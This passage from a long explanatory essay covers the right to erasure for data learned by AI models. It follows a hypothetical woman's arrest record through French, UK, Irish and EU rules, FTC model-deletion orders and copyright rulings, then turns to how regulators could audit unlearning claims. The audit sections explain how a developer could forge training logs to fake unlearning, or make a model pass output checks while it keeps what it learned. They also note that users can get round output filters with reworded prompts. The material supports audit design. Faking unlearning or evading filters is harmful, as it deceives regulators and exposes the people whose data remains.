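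CNIL considers how sensitive the information is and what harm its disclosure could do to Joan. It weighs this against whether a remedy is feasible for the developer, how much money, computation and staff time it would require, and what environmental damage it would cause.

In one of CNIL's examples, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase his data. The model draws on many public sources and gives users accurate information about the roles of certain public figures, and retraining it would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In another example, a model trained on real insurance cases reveals the financial settlement of one person's claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the person hadn't objected to the use of his data for training.

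Joan's case partly resembles both. She is a private person who could lose a job over her information, like the man with the insurance claim, but it is held in a very expensive model trained on public sources. If the chatbot wrongly said that a court had convicted her, her objection would be stronger, because CNIL lists false accusations of criminal conduct among the harms that can justify one.

CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy because it erases data "at the heart of the model". The experiments on incomplete forget sets showed that this works only if the developer's list of data to remove covers everything that could teach the model the same fact. Developers may save up requests and retrain periodically, which is sensible because a full retraining costs about the same for one request as for a thousand.

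A developer normally has one month to answer a request, and can extend this by two months if the requests are complex or numerous. Most training schedules are much longer than that. If the developer can't retrain in time, CNIL allows it to use a filter until the next model is ready, or to keep the filter if retraining would be disproportionate. A filter is therefore probably the usual answer for a large language model.

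The filter has to be "sufficiently effective and robust", and CNIL explains that users must be unable to circumvent it. Read literally, this is very demanding for a public chatbot that millions of people can question in any language. If regulators enforced it strictly, many developers that had ruled out retraining as too expensive would have filters that weren't good enough either.

Weighing costs also makes it easier for developers of larger models to refuse to retrain them, because retraining a larger model costs more. Yet larger models also tend to memorise more, so they are more likely to have memorised information about Joan.

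CNIL limits this advantage by tying it to current technology. If unlearning methods improve, developers could have to grant requests they may refuse today. CNIL calls the field promising but names only retraining and filters as the main options at present. A developer with a proof of certified unlearning would therefore have to persuade the regulator of the proof's value.

### Filters in the United Kingdom

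If Joan had moved to Leeds instead of Lyon, a filter might not be enough. In May 2024 the ICO asked how developers could build people's rights into generative AI, and it received 28 responses, 11 of them from the creative industries. It announced its conclusions on December 12 in *Generative AI developers, it’s time to tell people* (2024).

Developers and industry groups mostly said that retraining a model to remove personal data was impractical or impossible. They wanted to handle erasure and correction in the application, mainly with output filters. One large developer also said that deployers, the businesses that put a model into their own products, should bear the main responsibility. But the ICO pointed out, as Slaughter and May notes, that a business using a closed model may have little real control over how the model behaves.

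Civil society groups replied that a model is unlawful if its developer can't respect people's rights, and that the developer must then retrain the model on data the developer may lawfully use. They accepted that new technology may need new ways of honouring those rights but didn't want to rely on untested ones. They also doubted that filters work, because users can often get around them with cleverly worded prompts.

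The ICO partly agreed with the critics, writing that filters may not be sufficient because "they do not actually remove the data from the model". Developers must have ways to fulfil requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the trained model itself. Without effective ways to do this, their use of the data may be unlawful.

CNIL agrees that a filter leaves the data in place, but it lets a developer rely on a good enough filter when retraining costs too much. The ICO instead insists on a mechanism for the model, though it doesn't name one it would accept. It complained that industry had supplied no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures, and most of what respondents told it about machine unlearning was theoretical.

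The developers' claim about feasibility is largely correct, given how little exact and certified methods can do for large language models. It is less persuasive as an excuse, because they chose to collect the data knowing they had no way to remove it. But applying the civil society position to every valid request would make it nearly impossible to offer a model trained on the open web, and regulators have so far been unwilling to go that far.

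In 2025 the ICO began supervising 11 AI developers, chosen for their market share, their use of riskier training data and the likelihood that they would break the rules. On October 8, 2026, it announced that ten of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had changed their practices or promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The eleventh, xAI, is under formal investigation.

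Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, to explain why it processes their data at each stage of building a model. Apple said it would document its reasons for using training data and its exclusion filters. These changes may help someone like Joan understand what happened to her data, but they don't remove it from a model.

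Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, writes that the ICO accepts that how a person can get their details removed from a trained model remains an open problem. The article quotes the ICO telling readers of Privacy Laws & Business that current training practices "present technical challenges" under UK law, and that it is raising the problem with the government. The ICO therefore still has no practical answer to the question it put to developers in 2024, and Parliament may now have to provide one.

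Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the ICO is seeing more evidence that people can extract training data from models. The ICO warned that this data may include passwords, which an attacker could use to break into other systems.

### Prevention in Ireland and a proposal in Australia

Joan could complain to CNIL from Lyon, but another authority might take charge of the case. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main European office leads on cross-border complaints. For many of the largest technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

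The Data Protection Commission prefers to intervene before companies process the data. It worked with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to its September report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The report describes a voluntary process meant to influence a product's design before launch. It has separate headings for transparency, legal grounds, the right to object and limits on how much data companies use, but none for erasure.

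This approach can work well for data that no model has yet learned. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that people's AI agents could read. The regulator told them that this would break the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it, so nobody will have to remove those messages from the weights later. To benefit in the same way, Joan would have had to object before the developer trained on the local paper's story.

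Australia was still debating whether to adopt a general right to erasure while European regulators were arguing over how to apply theirs. A government review proposed the right in early 2023, and the government agreed in principle that September, but the privacy reforms passed in late 2024 left it out. The review also proposed an exception for technically impossible requests, which AI developers would surely invoke. For some information that law enforcement might need, it suggested quarantine, which is close to sealing, instead of erasure.

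### The EU proposal on sensitive data left in models

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These categories include information about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions fits model training neatly, yet anyone who scrapes the web on a large scale is likely to collect some of this data. On a strict reading, a large share of existing language models could be unlawful for that reason alone.

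Jameson explains that, under the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, incidental collection of sensitive data may fall outside the prohibition on processing it if the processing resembles a search engine's, the developer didn't intend to collect such data, it was hard to know in advance that the scraper would, and the developer takes measures to prevent the data from spreading. The comparison with search engines is generous, because a language model, unlike a search engine, has no separate link to remove.

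The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law proposed in November 2025, would go further and add an exception to the GDPR itself. Developers would have to take steps to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they still found in a training dataset or a model. If removal required disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place, provided they effectively prevented the system from using it in outputs or disclosing it to others.

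For sensitive data, this would write into law much the same compromise that CNIL reached in guidance. It reflects what developers can actually do, and a duty they can fulfil may protect people better than a ban that nobody enforces. Its weakness is the word "disproportionate". The developer would make the first estimate of the effort and, for a model that took months to train, would nearly always find it too great, so the exception would probably become the rule.

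The package would also make it easier to rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, while giving people an unconditional right to object. Privacy campaigner Max Schrems told The Irish Times that everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use" (*Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). Kitson reports that 64 percent of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed a plan to allow such use without prior consent (*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, 2026). That plan appears to be the one described here. It was still a proposal on November 26, 2026, so the final wording may differ.

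The proposal's exception for sensitive data would expressly let a developer leave a stranger's diagnosis in the weights behind a filter, but it wouldn't cover Joan's arrest, because information about criminal offences comes under Article 10 of the GDPR, not Article 9. Article 10 generally requires specific legal authorisation to process such information. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to reports of criminal proceedings even if nobody ever established that the person committed an offence.

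### What Joan could obtain

| Rule or position | Definition it comes closest to | Likely result for Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Behavioural, judged by outputs alone | A filter |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Behavioural, including attacks on the weights | Rights over the model if an attacker could extract the arrest |
| California's AB 1008 | Behavioural, since the system must be "capable of outputting" the data | Probably nothing, because her data came from public sources |
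| CNIL | Retraining baseline, or behavioural if retraining costs too much | A filter now, and a next model trained without her pages |
| ICO | Removal from the model, by no stated method | A stronger claim, but no established way to satisfy it |
| Digital Omnibus | Removal, or behavioural if removal takes too much effort | No direct effect, because the exception excludes criminal data |

*The results assume that each rule applies to her.*

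None of these rules uses certified unlearning as its standard. Regulators ask whether someone can extract the information or whether the developer has removed it, and a bound on the statistical distance from a retrained model doesn't directly establish either.

In Lyon, Joan would most likely get a filter and a promise about the next model. An argument based on *GC and Others* might get her something more useful. One person in that case complained about links to old reports of an investigation that had ended without a trial. The court held that even when a search engine may keep such links, it must, on request, arrange the results so that the current legal position comes first. If a court applied the same reasoning to a chatbot, any answer that mentioned Joan's arrest would have to begin by saying that prosecutors dropped the charge.

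## When authorities order a model deleted

An authority that trusts neither filters nor unlearning can order a company to destroy the model, which removes the need to test what it retains. The best-known model deletion orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, which usually obtains them through settlements. Mintz (2024), a law firm, traces the remedy to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The order in that case covered "any algorithms or equations" that came "in whole or in part" from the data.

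### Everalbum's face recognition models

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched the feature on, but it switched the feature on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union and gave them no way to turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

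The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face embeddings of users who had not consented to them. Face embeddings are lists of numbers that software computes from a face to recognise it. Within the same 90 days, the company had to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information, including photos, from Ever's users.

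This definition depends on how the company made a model, regardless of what the model retains. The company would have to delete a model even if it had memorised nobody's face, passed every behavioural test after unlearning, or received a certificate of statistical closeness, because the company would still have used the photos to develop it. Only a model trained afresh without the photos clearly falls outside the definition. In effect, the order enforces the retraining baseline by requiring the company to delete the old model and leaving it to decide whether a new one is worth the cost.

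The words "in part" set no minimum, so one user's photo among a million would be enough. The definition is less clear about models derived from the original. If Everalbum had fine-tuned a new model from the old weights, the photos would arguably have helped develop that model too. A new model trained only on the old model's outputs would be harder to classify.

As proof, the company had to send the FTC written statements, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted everything. If a lawsuit or another legal duty required it to keep something, it had to describe what it was keeping and why, and delete it within 30 days of the duty ending. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff.

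A year later the company, by then renamed Paravision, filed a compliance report that covered the deletions in a single sentence, which referred to its own sworn statements. Paravision also stated in the report that none of the technology it sells was trained on data from Ever. The loss of the old models hadn't put it out of business, because it was now selling face recognition trained on public datasets, purchased images and data from consenting employees.

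### Children's data and false shoplifting alerts

The next case involved a weight loss app for children as young as eight, run by WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo. The FTC alleged that the companies collected children's personal information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to say they were over 13. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show that they were under 13, and kept their access.

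In March 2022 the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the terms, which closely follow Everalbum's. They cover models developed "in whole or in part" using the children's information, and they require the same sworn statement within the same 90-day limit.

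The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned how its face recognition system affected people as well as where the system's data came from. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used the system in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff who acted on them followed customers, searched them, and accused them in front of friends or family. False alerts were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Some of the images in Rite Aid's database came from news stories. A picture like the one of Joan Pruitt in the local paper, above a report of her arrest outside a pharmacy, could have ended up there.

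Rite Aid agreed in December 2023 to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. A federal court entered the order in February 2024, according to the FTC's *Decision*. The order also required Rite Aid to delete customers' photos and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived from such data", according to the law firm Baker Botts. HIPAA Journal reports that the company had 45 days to delete the images. It had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing, according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm. Its chief executive also had to certify every year that the company was following the order.

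Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had built from them. Everalbum's deletion clause didn't require this. Such an instruction doesn't guarantee that recipients delete their copies, but they can no longer claim they weren't told to.

### The FTC's retreat in 2026

In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order against General Motors, which it had accused of collecting and selling people's driving data without their informed consent. The *Decision and Order* requires General Motors to delete the data it had kept, including data that algorithms generated from the original records. But the deletion clause doesn't mention models, and it lets the company keep data it needs for research or developing products.

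The order defines deletion as removing information so that it "is not maintained in retrievable form" and nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. Applied to a language model, this would be close to a behavioural definition. It would also be fairly lenient, since using a carefully built attack to extract memorised text hardly counts as retrieving it in the normal course of business. The order is stricter about copies held by other companies. General Motors must ask the companies that received the data to delete it, and can't share more data with them until they confirm receiving the instructions.

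The FTC's settlement with the dating site OkCupid that March required no deletion. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, wrote to an OkCupid founder that the site must have a "HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid then gave Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, with location and demographic data, to train face recognition models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that there was no formal agreement, that users had no chance to refuse, and that the transfer broke OkCupid's privacy policy. Under the settlement, OkCupid only had to promise not to misrepresent its data practices. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of anything.

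Clarifai deleted the material anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), it certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had deleted any models trained on the data. It didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use. The public therefore knows less about these deletions than about Everalbum's, where an order at least defined what the company had to delete.

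On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open, according to Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026). They add that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion either. The FTC had already cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) connects that decision to the Trump administration's plan to remove barriers to AI.

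### Deterrence and proportion

Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, gave the main argument for deletion after the Everalbum case. In remarks quoted by Weil (2021), she compared deleting a model to making a company hand back money from a deceptive sale. Someone who collects data unlawfully, she argued, should also give up the benefits, "here, the algorithms". If Everalbum had only had to delete the photos, it would have kept the algorithms it wanted them for. EPIC makes the same argument.

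The argument is stronger because the FTC often can't fine a company for a first offence. In a letter about the Everalbum order, the FTC urged Congress to give it that power. Until Congress does, losing the model may be the only serious penalty a first-time offender faces.

A deletion order costs a company more and is a stronger deterrent if it comes while the model is still making money. Clarifai received the photos in 2014 and reported deleting the models in 2026. Face recognition improved so much in those twelve years that the early models were probably worth very little by then, and the company had already used them.

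The objection to deleting a model is that it also destroys what the company built lawfully. This objection is weak when a face recognition model was trained mainly on photos the company had no right to use, but much stronger for a general language model. Joan's 40 pages would be 0.000004 percent of a training set of a billion pages, yet under the definition in the Everalbum order, the company could have to delete the whole model because of them. That would erase everything the model had learned from the other pages, and businesses that had done nothing wrong would lose a tool they relied on.

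None of the FTC orders described here involved a general-purpose language model, and a regulator seems very unlikely to order one deleted over Joan's arrest. The threat of deletion is therefore weaker where the stakes are highest. If a developer can make its model too valuable to delete by mixing unlawful data with enough lawful data, the threat mainly deters small companies.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, propose matching the remedy to the seriousness of the violation, from targeted unlearning up to destruction of the whole model. They also worry that incomplete technical fixes could replace real accountability. The remedy should be proportionate, but seriousness can't be measured only by how much of the training data was unlawful. A million stolen medical records might be a tiny part of a general model's training data and still justify a drastic order. One compromise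 would let the developer run the old model until the next scheduled version, trained without the unlawful data, is ready, and then require it to destroy the old one. The developer would keep most of the value it got from lawful data, but the people whose data it took would have to wait for the old model to be destroyed.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

Copyright law had a destruction remedy long before anyone trained a model. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the plates, moulds and other articles used to reproduce them. German law lets a copyright owner demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless this would be disproportionate, and courts must consider third parties' interests. Because the remedy is aimed at copies, it matters a great deal whether a model's weights contain one, and two European courts gave different answers to that question within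 a week of each other.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the text in response to simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in the weights was itself copying. The lyrics were spread across numbers that no one could read directly, but the court still treated them as copied because the right prompt could reproduce them. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them, didn't cover lyrics that stayed in the finished model.

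The court granted an injunction and ordered OpenAI to disclose information and pay damages. An injunction could cost a developer as much as an order to destroy the model. Since a filter would leave the lyrics in the weights, the developer has to buy a licence, remove the lyrics or stop using the model. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026.

A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court reached the opposite result for an image generator. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any of it had happened in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

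The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, like a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that it had to contain a copy, or have once contained one, and Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Training had changed the weights without storing the pictures in them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, because early versions of the model sometimes generated Getty's watermark. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

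The two courts disagree less than the results suggest, because they had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics, while Getty's argument didn't depend on the model storing its photographs. Both rulings are compatible with the research on memorisation. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the Llama model that reproduced the first Harry Potter book probably contains a copy of it, but may contain no copy of a novel that few people have read.

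A developer can train a model abroad on works it has no licence for, then offer the model in the United Kingdom. Under the English ruling, if the model memorised none of the works, their owners have no claim to have the weights destroyed, however much the model gained from them. The Everalbum definition would have covered such a model, because it depends on how a model was trained, regardless of what it contains.

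### The books Anthropic had to destroy

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company over its use of their books. Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them, except where it had a legal duty to preserve them.

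The settlement didn't require Anthropic to destroy or retrain any model. That follows from Alsup's ruling, which treated the pirated library as unlawful but the training as lawful. The company gives up the data but keeps what it may have learned from them, which is nearly the reverse of Slaughter's approach.

The money makes up for some of this. A $1.5 billion payment can discourage piracy without taking a working model away from its users, and the FTC could not have imposed a comparable sum on Everalbum. The settlement may be better than deletion for an author who wanted to be paid, but it does nothing for one who never wanted a model to learn from her book, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

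### Promises to unlearn music

*Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) describes how some companies that want to train models on music assure musicians that the developer can always remove a song later. Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy, who campaigns on the issue, calls this practically a fiction. He warns that a promise to remove works from future training isn't "equivalent to proving that an existing model has actually forgotten them".

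Castle has an interest in persuading musicians to insist on consent and payment up front, and Houghton doesn't name a company or test a product. But research on other kinds of model supports the warning. Leaving a song out of the next training run, or blocking requests for it, doesn't change the current weights. In language models, material has sometimes come back after approximate unlearning.

A complete forget set is also hard to compile for music, because a popular song may be in the training data as a studio recording, a remix, several live versions and dozens of covers. If a developer removed only the licensed recording, the model might still be able to reproduce the tune.

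A company could honestly promise to remove a record label's catalogue from a model if it planned for removal before training. It could confine each label's catalogue to a separate add-on component and delete that component when the licence ended. It would also have to make sure that no other component had learned from the same recordings, and that it hadn't used the add-on's output to train anything else.

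For a model built in the ordinary way, a musician would do better with a contract that doesn't mention unlearning. It could instead require two things the developer knows how to do: leave the recordings out of every new model after a certain date, and stop using the old models by a later date.

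## What a regulator can check

A developer's promise to remove data from a model is useful only if someone can tell whether the developer removed it. Suppose the developer writes to Joan Pruitt in Lyon to say that its model has forgotten her 40 pages. She doesn't believe it and complains to the CNIL.

The evidence needed to prove the letter false depends on what the developer means by "forgotten". If it claims to have retrained the model without Joan's pages, the best evidence of a breach would be a record that the new training run used one of them, and the developer holds that record. If it claims the model is statistically close to a retrained one, the breach might be a mistake in the proof or code that doesn't follow the proof, and the developer holds the code too. If it claims only that the chatbot no longer mentions the arrest, a single answer that mentions it is enough to disprove the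 claim, and Joan can look for one herself.

### Why the weights can't settle it

CNIL could demand the new model's weights, but identical weights can come from different data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain how a company could use this to fake unlearning.

Different batches of training data can change a model in the same way, because each training step depends only on the batch's average gradient. Suppose Joan's page would raise a certain weight by 4 and the only other page in the batch would raise it by 2, for an average of 3. Two other pages that would raise it by 5 and 1 also average 3, so the weight ends up in the same place. If the other weights matched too, those two pages could replace Joan's batch without changing the model.

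A forger has to match every weight at once, which is much harder, but large batches help. If σ² is the total variance of a single page's update and b is the number of pages in a batch, the chance that the batch's average update differs from the overall average by t or more is at most

σ² / (b t²)

A batch ten times larger cuts this limit to a tenth. Two batches that are each within t of the average are within 2t of each other, so one sufficiently large batch can nearly always replace another.

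A developer can use the same trick on training logs. These logs record the batch used at each step and the weights before and after it. An inspector can repeat any step and check that the result matches the recorded weights, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. Researchers designed the logs to expose people who steal a finished model, since a thief has no record of how it was trained. But a developer that only pretends to unlearn has the whole record, and needs to change only the steps that used Joan's pages.

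Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small model that recognises handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps produced weights at a distance of only about 0.000001 from the recorded ones.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" (Thudi et al., 2022) concludes that a company can make a checkable claim only about the procedure it followed, and that outsiders have to audit that procedure. Certified unlearning needs an audit too, because a proof about a method doesn't show that the developer used it.

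### How convincing a forged log can be

Later researchers disagreed about whether such a log would fool a careful inspector. Baluta and colleagues took the strictest position, according to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024). They held that the same software, hardware and random seeds should reproduce every step exactly, so any error is a sign of forgery. They also proved that the existing forging methods can't reach zero error.

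Suliman and colleagues think that rule is too strict when the inspector doesn't have the original hardware. They could reproduce training exactly on the same type of chip after switching off certain speed optimisations, but not on a different type. An inspector who sets the tolerance using one type of chip might reject a genuine log made on another.

In tests where the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors in the forged steps were usually at least 10,000 times larger than ordinary rounding differences, so an informed inspector would catch them. But when the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100, and the model used a low-precision number format called bfloat16, the errors in some forgeries were within the ordinary range or only about ten times outside it. None of the models tested had more than 6 million weights.

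Joan's case resembles the one that favours the forger. Her pages would be scattered through the training run, usually one to a batch, and developers often train large models in bfloat16. The developer would have to get away with all 40 forged steps, but an inspector may never look at them. If CNIL repeats a random 1 percent of the steps, the chance that it includes at least one of the 40 is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

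Repeating every step would take about as much computation as training the model again.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a mathematical limit on how common successful forgeries can be, and the limit shrinks as the inspector tolerates less error. A random substitute is therefore unlikely to work, but the developer may not have to choose at random. Suppose another news site had reprinted the local paper's story word for word and Joan had left it off her list. The developer could swap one copy for the other in the log, and every step would still match exactly, so the forgery would pass even the zero-error rule. An inspector might still notice that the reprint appeared in the log twice as often as other pages.

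During training, a developer could give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the training log, a short code that would reveal any later edits because it changes if anyone alters the file. Thudi and colleagues object that the developer could present a forged log as the record of a second training run. But a genuine second run would normally end with noticeably different weights, so a regulator that had also kept the old weights would have good reason to be suspicious if the new ones were nearly the same.

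### Planted markers

Someone who controls the data before training can plant a marker in it. *SMS* (2025) describes how users can hide markers, called seeds, in the data they contribute and later question the model to find out whether the company faked a deletion. The method assumes that the company trains honestly, may cheat when unlearning, and doesn't know what the seeds are.

A random ten-digit number would make a good marker, because a model that had never been trained on it would have one chance in 10 billion of guessing it. If the model produces the number, it almost certainly learned it from the marked data. If it doesn't, that proves little, since the model may have been trained on the data without memorising the number.

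Joan can't use this method because she didn't write the pages about her and the training is over. A regulator could publish pages about invented people, wait for scrapers to collect them, ask the developer to delete them, and test the next model. This would be like ordering background checks on volunteers with cleared records. The developer must not be able to tell which people are invented, or it could take special care with their deletion. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites research in which dishonest companies could defeat some schemes of this kind.

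### Membership inference

Membership inference needs no preparation. The tester gives the model one of Joan's pages and measures the probability the model assigns to the text, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. To judge whether the probability is suspiciously high, the tester needs to compare it with the probability of similar text that the model certainly never processed. News stories published after the training ended would qualify, but they mention newer events, so any difference in probability might only reflect their date.

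Copies can also cause false alarms. If the developer removed the local paper's story but kept a rewrite that Joan had missed, the model might still respond to the story as if it had been trained on it, and the test could wrongly suggest that the developer had lied. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would lead to about 10 wrongful accusations for every 1,000 complaints against companies that had complied. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites several papers that caution against reading too much into such tests. A positive result seems like a good reason to investigate but weak grounds for a fine, especially as the developer could answer it with a forged log.

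The test is stronger when the auditor can run the training. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use it to check claims about ε, which measures how far an unlearned model may be from a retrained one. In each run, their auditor randomly picks half of a group of candidate examples, trains a model on that half and the data outside the group, and then applies the unlearning method to that half. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which candidates were in the training data. If the unlearning worked perfectly, about half the guesses would be right. A higher share of correct guesses implies a minimum value for ε.

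On a set of small photographs, this lower limit was often above 50 for methods without a valid proof. An observer may already be right almost every time at ε = 5. The highest figure, 142.5, came from a method with a published proof, but that proof assumes the training objective has the simple bowl shape described earlier, and a neural network's doesn't. A regulator could therefore catch a developer that relied on a proof that didn't apply to its model.

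Passing this audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. One certified method, which Koloskova also helped design, had a lower limit near zero even when the researchers set its ε to 100,000, a value that guarantees practically nothing. Either the method forgets far better than its proof guarantees or the audit missed what remained. Results also varied between datasets. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, had a lower limit of 79.5 on the photographs but only 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays.

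The audit took at least 60 rounds of training and unlearning for each method that lacked a valid proof, which is feasible for a small model but not for a commercial chatbot. It also tests the method in general, so it wouldn't show whether the developer had ever used that method on Joan's pages.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers involved. A developer could in principle use one to prove that it had trained a model on a particular dataset while keeping both secret, but producing the proof takes far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image model. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and each step for a large language model requires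 much more computation.

Their own system lets a developer prove only how well a model predicts a given text. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing a code that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. Generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the main operations that the prototype covers. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

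CNIL could use a system like this to check the probability the model assigns to "Police arrested Joan Pruitt for shoplifting" without receiving the weights. CNIL still wouldn't learn which data the developer had used. The developer could also commit to one model and offer the public another, unless it proved separately that the chatbot's answers came from the committed weights.

Other systems are designed to prove which data a developer used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* generates proofs during fine-tuning, based on a dataset the developer committed to in advance. If the developer later removes someone's data, it has to update or withdraw those proofs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known ways of forging training steps. But the model learned about Joan before fine-tuning, so proofs about fine-tuning don't cover that stage.

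Secure hardware is probably more practical for large models. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter, and then sign a statement of what ran there. The chip trains the model as usual, so this needs far less extra computation than a cryptographic proof. But the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection.

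Neither approach shows where the data came from, as Thudi and colleagues point out about proofs of computation. A developer could reword Joan's pages, train on the new versions, and truthfully prove that none of the 40 original files was in the dataset. Changing one word changes a file's fingerprint, and models in the *Hubble* experiments learned personal details from paraphrases. An inspector would have to search the dataset for the information in Joan's pages as well as for exact copies.

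### Three thousand questions about Joan

Testing the chatbot from outside is much simpler. Suppose it reveals the arrest in a share p of its answers. The chance that n independent questions all get clean answers is (1 − p)^n, so for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one leak, CNIL needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

If the chatbot leaks in 1 of 1,000 answers, n is 2,995. When the leak rate p is small, n is approximately 3/p, so a leak in 1 of 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 questions.

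If all 3,000 answers are clean, CNIL can say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. If people asked about Joan 5,000 times a year, a rate just under that limit would still produce nearly five leaks.

The result also covers only the kinds of question that CNIL asked. Suppose 1 percent of users' questions quote the opening of the local paper's story, and the chatbot reveals the arrest in 10 percent of its answers to those questions but never in answer to any others. The overall leak rate is again 1 in 1,000. But CNIL could ask 3 million questions about Joan that don't quote the story and never find a leak. If it knew to quote the story, 29 questions would give it a 95 percent chance of finding one.

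A correct answer may also be a lucky guess, because shoplifting is a common charge. CNIL should ask the same questions about invented women and compare the results. It should also use ordinary accounts, so the company can't give investigators different answers than other users get.

A model can also pass the usual output checks for unlearning while its internal knowledge stays in place. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) presents a deception that does this, which succeeded about 97 percent of the time on image classifiers. A company that used it would be cheating if it had promised to remove the data, but not if it had promised only to control the model's answers.

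Zhou and colleagues' own check compares the intermediate numbers that the old and new models compute for the forgotten examples, and does the same for similar examples that the company kept. If the numbers changed much more for the forgotten examples, the new model probably did unlearn them. The check was right 98.9 percent of the time for whole categories of image and 94.9 percent for individual images, and it caught more than 99 percent of the deceptions. But the auditor needs both models and has to trust that the software reports their internal numbers accurately. Someone also has to keep the old model, with whatever it memorised, until the audit is over.

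### Evidence that the developer produces

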